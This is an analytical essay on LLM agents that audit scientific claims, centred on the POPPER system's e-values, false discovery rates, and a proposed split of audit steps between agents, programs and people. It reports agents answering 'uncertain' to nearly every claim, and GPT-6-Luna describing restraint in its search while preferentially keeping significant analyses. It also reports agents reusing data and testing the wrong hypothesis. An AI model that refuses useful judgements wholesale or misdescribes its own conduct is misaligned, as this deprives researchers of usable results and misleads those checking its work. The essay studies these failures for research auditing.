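Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from fields such as sociology and economics, and on claims about genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. They created false claims by shuffling the columns of the datasets. The table shows how often each system validated a false claim when the intended limit was 0.10.

| System | Published findings | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
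|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 0.134 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values, instead of e-values | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.173 |
| POPPER with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.230 | 0.780 | Not reported |

POPPER stayed close to the limit and validated 58% to 64% of the true claims, but its guarantee depends on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, it validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims, although it combined the evidence with the same formula. With OpenAI's o1, the most cautious model, it validated only 3.1% of those false claims but just 34% of the true ones. All of these models date from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was used for the first three rows.

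In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 of them true, POPPER's rates for interleukin-2 would let 58 true claims and 74 false ones pass. For this reason, Huang and colleagues warn against treating validated claims as discoveries. They suggest applying a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the e-values. Keeping *k* of 100 claims at a 10% false discovery rate requires each of the *k* to have an e-value of at least 1,000/*k*. ZAP70's e-value of 30.78 would be enough only if at least 32 other claims also met the threshold.

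Nine computational biologists also tried 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast, and Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Only nine of the tasks contained a true claim, so the comparison could have missed a large difference.

They also used a language model to sort 128 failed runs by cause and checked a sample of its labels by hand. In 36% of the runs, the agent had misinterpreted a p-value or overlooked a reason to distrust it. Another 28% failed because the tests were too weak to settle anything, 17% because a test's null hypothesis did not follow from the claim's, and 9% because the code was faulty. Only one run contained made-up information.

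### An agent that built its own null model

In one run, POPPER's execution agent did something close to a random-gene audit while testing whether the DNA around the gene MAK16 contains an unusual number of variants associated with immune traits.

The agent marked out a region for MAK16 based on a distance of 100,000 DNA letters, looked up the region's variants in a public catalogue of genetic associations, and counted the strong associations with immune traits. It then repeated the count 500 times, each time using a random region of the same length on a randomly chosen chromosome. It compared MAK16's count with the 500 random counts to calculate an empirical p-value.

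This design is sensible, and a human analyst might well have chosen it, but it matches the regions only on length. Many stretches of the genome contain no genes, and variants associated with traits tend to lie near genes. The region around MAK16 could therefore stand out from random regions simply because it contains a gene. Comparing it with regions around other genes would remove that advantage. Picking the chromosome first also gives short chromosomes too much weight.

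How the agent counts matters even more here than in an ordinary audit. If no random region matches MAK16, the correct p-value is (0 + 1)/(500 + 1), or about 0.002, which gives an e-value of 11.2 and validates the claim in one round. An agent that doesn't add one gets a p-value of zero and an infinite e-value, which no later test could lower. In another published run, the agent's code did add one, but POPPER's prompts do not require it.

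### Does the null hypothesis imply what the agent tests?

POPPER's guarantee depends on three assumptions: each test's null hypothesis follows from the claim's, the agent chooses each test without having seen that test's data, and the p-values are valid.

The first assumption often fails for causal claims. To test whether the gene GRAP2 regulates interleukin-2, the design agent proposed checking whether the two correlate across tissues, expecting no correlation if GRAP2 had no regulatory role. But any gene active mainly in immune cells will tend to correlate with interleukin-2, because some tissues contain more immune cells than others. GRAP2 is a true regulator according to the laboratory screen that Huang and colleagues used as their reference, but the test would also have passed many genes that don't regulate interleukin-2.

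The relevance checker gave this test 0.8 out of 1. Its rubric covers the strength of the evidence, the connection to the mechanism and the predictive value, but not whether one null hypothesis implies the other. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests with the same rubric, and the checker's scores correlated with theirs at 0.55. Because the rubric omits implication, this agreement is little evidence that the checker can judge it.

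Shuffled data cannot reveal this weakness, because shuffling removes the correlation between immune genes along with everything else. All the false claims in the benchmark are therefore easy to reject. The error rate is probably higher than 8% on false claims from real data, such as a claim that a gene regulates interleukin-2 when it is only active in immune cells. Tumour subtype raises the same problem for CDO1.

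The assumption is much safer for predictive claims. If a signature has no relationship with relapse, it should have none in any cohort. Suppose an agent tests it by label permutation in three held-out cohorts and gets p-values of 0.04, 0.20 and 0.01. The e-values are 2.5, 1.12 and 5. Their product is 14, which passes at the 10% level, although no cohort would have passed alone.

### Has the agent already seen the data?

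POPPER's design agent is supposed to see only descriptions of the tables. Its prompt also includes example rows, but a few rows reveal little about tables with 85 million records in total. Reusing data is a bigger risk. In the talk *POPPER*, Jin (2025), one of the system's developers, lists "data is not reused" among the conditions for valid e-values. The design agent's prompt rules out only duplicate tests, not reuse of the same data. In the GRAP2 run, the agent's second proposal used the same tissue-expression table as its first. The relevance checker rejected that proposal for its low score, not because of the reuse.

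If an agent kept rewording one test and rerunning it on the same data, each run would multiply the product by the same e-value. Any p-value below 0.25 would eventually push the product to 10, so the error rate would be 25% instead of 10%. POPPER's limit of five tests for the gene claims happens to keep the rate just under 10% in this case, but with a limit of ten it would be 16%.

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) gives more recent evidence that it matters whether an analysis is fixed before the data are seen. Eleven language models analysed experiments with no treatment effect and could revise their analysis over ten rounds. When they worked on the complete data, they reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, about twice the intended 5%. When they had to fix each round's analysis before seeing that round's data, the rate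 was 5.4% to 7.9%.

### Are the p-values valid?

Jin said in April 2025 that language models were good at producing valid p-values but bad at producing e-values directly. Later evidence is less encouraging. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 425 tasks based on published studies and statistics courses. Each task consisted of a question and a dataset, and the model had to choose the statistical test itself. On the 222 harder tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion 58.3% of the time, but only 30.5% of the time with a p-value close to the reference answer.

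The benchmark's definition of "close" was generous. For a reference value of 0.01, it accepted any p-value from about 0.002 to 0.038. In POPPER, the ends of that range would give e-values of 10.9 and 2.6, so an error small enough to pass this benchmark could change POPPER's verdict.

In one task, a few outliers created a strong linear association between the number of mutations in a tumour and the share of cancer cells in the sample. GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers, ran a linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and its newer models may well do better.

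Random-gene p-values can be invalid even if the agent makes no mistake. The e-value formula requires a p-value that falls below any threshold *t* with probability at most *t* under the null hypothesis. Gene sampling doesn't guarantee this if the null hypothesis is that the genes have no association with the outcome, because co-expressed genes are not exchangeable with random ones.

In the earlier example of 50 genes with an average correlation of 0.05, a test that ignored co-expression would reach a p-value of 0.0025 in 10.4% of cases instead of 0.25%. That p-value is enough for validation in one round, so the first round alone would exceed the 10% error allowance. An agent that multiplies e-values from several gene sets should therefore base them on label permutation or on a test that corrects for co-expression.

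An agent can calculate a p-value correctly but test the wrong hypothesis. Huang and colleagues describe a false positive in which the design agent proposed testing whether variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect RAB39A's own expression in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and converted their score into a very low p-value. That result is not evidence about interleukin-2. Fa and Culjak cite this case when arguing for experiments. POPPER's formula would also accept p-values from a laboratory, but Fa and Culjak knew of no such use when they wrote in April 2026.

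### Agents as critics

Other systems give language models a larger role in deciding the verdict. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* is a benchmark in which several agents propose, criticise and try to refute scientific claims, including biomedical ones. In tests of five models, this process made them reject or avoid many more true claims, mostly by answering "uncertain". In many conditions the model accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate was undefined.

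"Uncertain" is often the right answer in a real audit, but it is useful only if the auditor can say what data would settle the question. A model that answers "uncertain" for nearly every claim has not done an audit. The bias also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious, whereas GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. Because it accepted nearly everything, that rate is roughly the proportion of false claims in its input, so the extra agents filtered out very little. Letting a model repeatedly refine its own answer increased false discoveries in every model tested.

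Xing's *TRIAGE* applies the same division of labour to drug discovery, where more than 90% of candidates fail in clinical trials. One agent nominates a target, such as a protein that a drug could block. Two others then challenge it, one by searching for evidence and the other by simulating what happens when the target is disturbed. Xing evaluates the system partly on the outcomes of past trials but, as with public tumour cohorts, these results may already be in a language model's training data.

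Agents also rarely suggest that an effect might be absent. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research questions taken from recent preprints. Although 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated the hypotheses, a program identified which ones predicted no effect. Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did.

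Such a prediction differs from the null hypothesis of a statistical test, which researchers usually hope to reject. POPPER's design agent states a null hypothesis every time because its prompt requires one. The habit is therefore easy to correct in an audit if the prompt includes a request for the prediction.

### Giving an agent a threshold

An agent that chooses its own standard of evidence is usually too lenient, but telling it the standard can make it far too strict. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents simulated investment returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average could. In some runs, Liu added a sentence telling the agents to say yes only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after allowing for everything they had tried.

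| Model | False positives without the rule | With the rule | True signals detected without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

A conventional statistical test with a 1% error rate would have detected about 25% of these signals, more than either GPT model did under the rule. Opus did slightly better than a conventional test with a similar error rate. The rule's effects varied greatly between models, and nobody could have predicted them from its wording.

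Applying the threshold in ordinary code avoids this. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI scientist that cannot finish a stage of its work until the result passes a set of programmed checks. Over 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and the draft presented a non-significant one as a finding. Checking for a missing or non-significant p-value requires no judgement, so it doesn't need a language model.

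### Which steps to delegate

The evidence suggests dividing an audit as follows.

| Step | Who should do it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Propose tests | Agent | Request an explicit null hypothesis, and fix each test before the agent sees its data |
| Check that the test's null hypothesis follows from the claim's | Person | Have an agent look for other explanations, such as tissue or subtype, that would produce the same result |
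| Write and run the code | Agent | Rerun the code on shuffled outcomes |
| Combine results and apply the threshold | Ordinary program | Settle the formula and the maximum number of tests in advance |
| Decide what the verdict covers | Person | List the parts of the original claim that no test addressed |

Rerunning the analysis on shuffled outcomes takes little extra work because the agent has already written the code. If the p-values are valid, about 5% of them should fall below 0.05. For a random-gene test, the auditor repeats the whole comparison with random genes after each shuffle. A share much higher than 5% would indicate a problem with co-expression. This checks only the final code, whereas rerunning the whole agent on shuffled data also checks the agent's search.

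The second row is the hardest to automate. A person who knows the field may see within a minute that immune genes correlate across tissues, but POPPER's design agent addressed the question and got it wrong. Newer models are probably better at this, but shuffled benchmarks cannot measure the improvement. A better test would use real data and negative controls.

### Keeping the auditor independent

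A second agent doesn't make an audit independent if it has the same information, goals and data as the first. Of these, information is the easiest to control. In another of Liu's experiments, one sentence about earlier research changed the verdicts on identical data. Claude Opus 5.5 reported success in 32% of samples when told that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and in 61% when told that research pointed to a genuine signal. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 34% and 87%.

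An AI scientist's report is full of such sentences. The auditing agent should therefore receive the rewritten claim, the data and the code, but not the proposer's account of why the genes matter. It needs the code so that it can apply the same scoring rule as the proposer, which a fair comparison requires.

The auditor's instructions need the same care. Fa and Culjak told two agents to find opposite results in one health survey, and both succeeded, so an agent told to refute a claim may well do so even if the claim is true. A neutral instruction with a fixed test is safer than an instruction to refute the claim. An agent's statements about its own restraint are not reliable evidence either. Gunsilius and colleagues describe how GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant.

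Using a different model for the audit can help, but two models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Bao and colleagues found that models without a separate reasoning step tend to propose similar hypotheses. They also found that language models used as judges rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, a difference that the experts' ratings did not support. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two cohorts of patients. If the laboratory can add either new data or a different model, but not both, new data are more valuable.

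Finally, someone other than the proposer should decide how many times the audit runs. Each POPPER run limits its error rate to 10%, but that limit no longer holds if a developer repeats the audit until it passes. With ten independent runs, a false claim could pass at least once up to 65% of the time. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that a weighted average of e-values is itself a valid e-value, so the auditor can fix the number of runs in advance and average their final e-values. If five runs on the same claim end at 30, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the average is 7.5, below the 10 needed to pass at the 10% level. The claim fails, although a developer who published only the first run could have called it validated.
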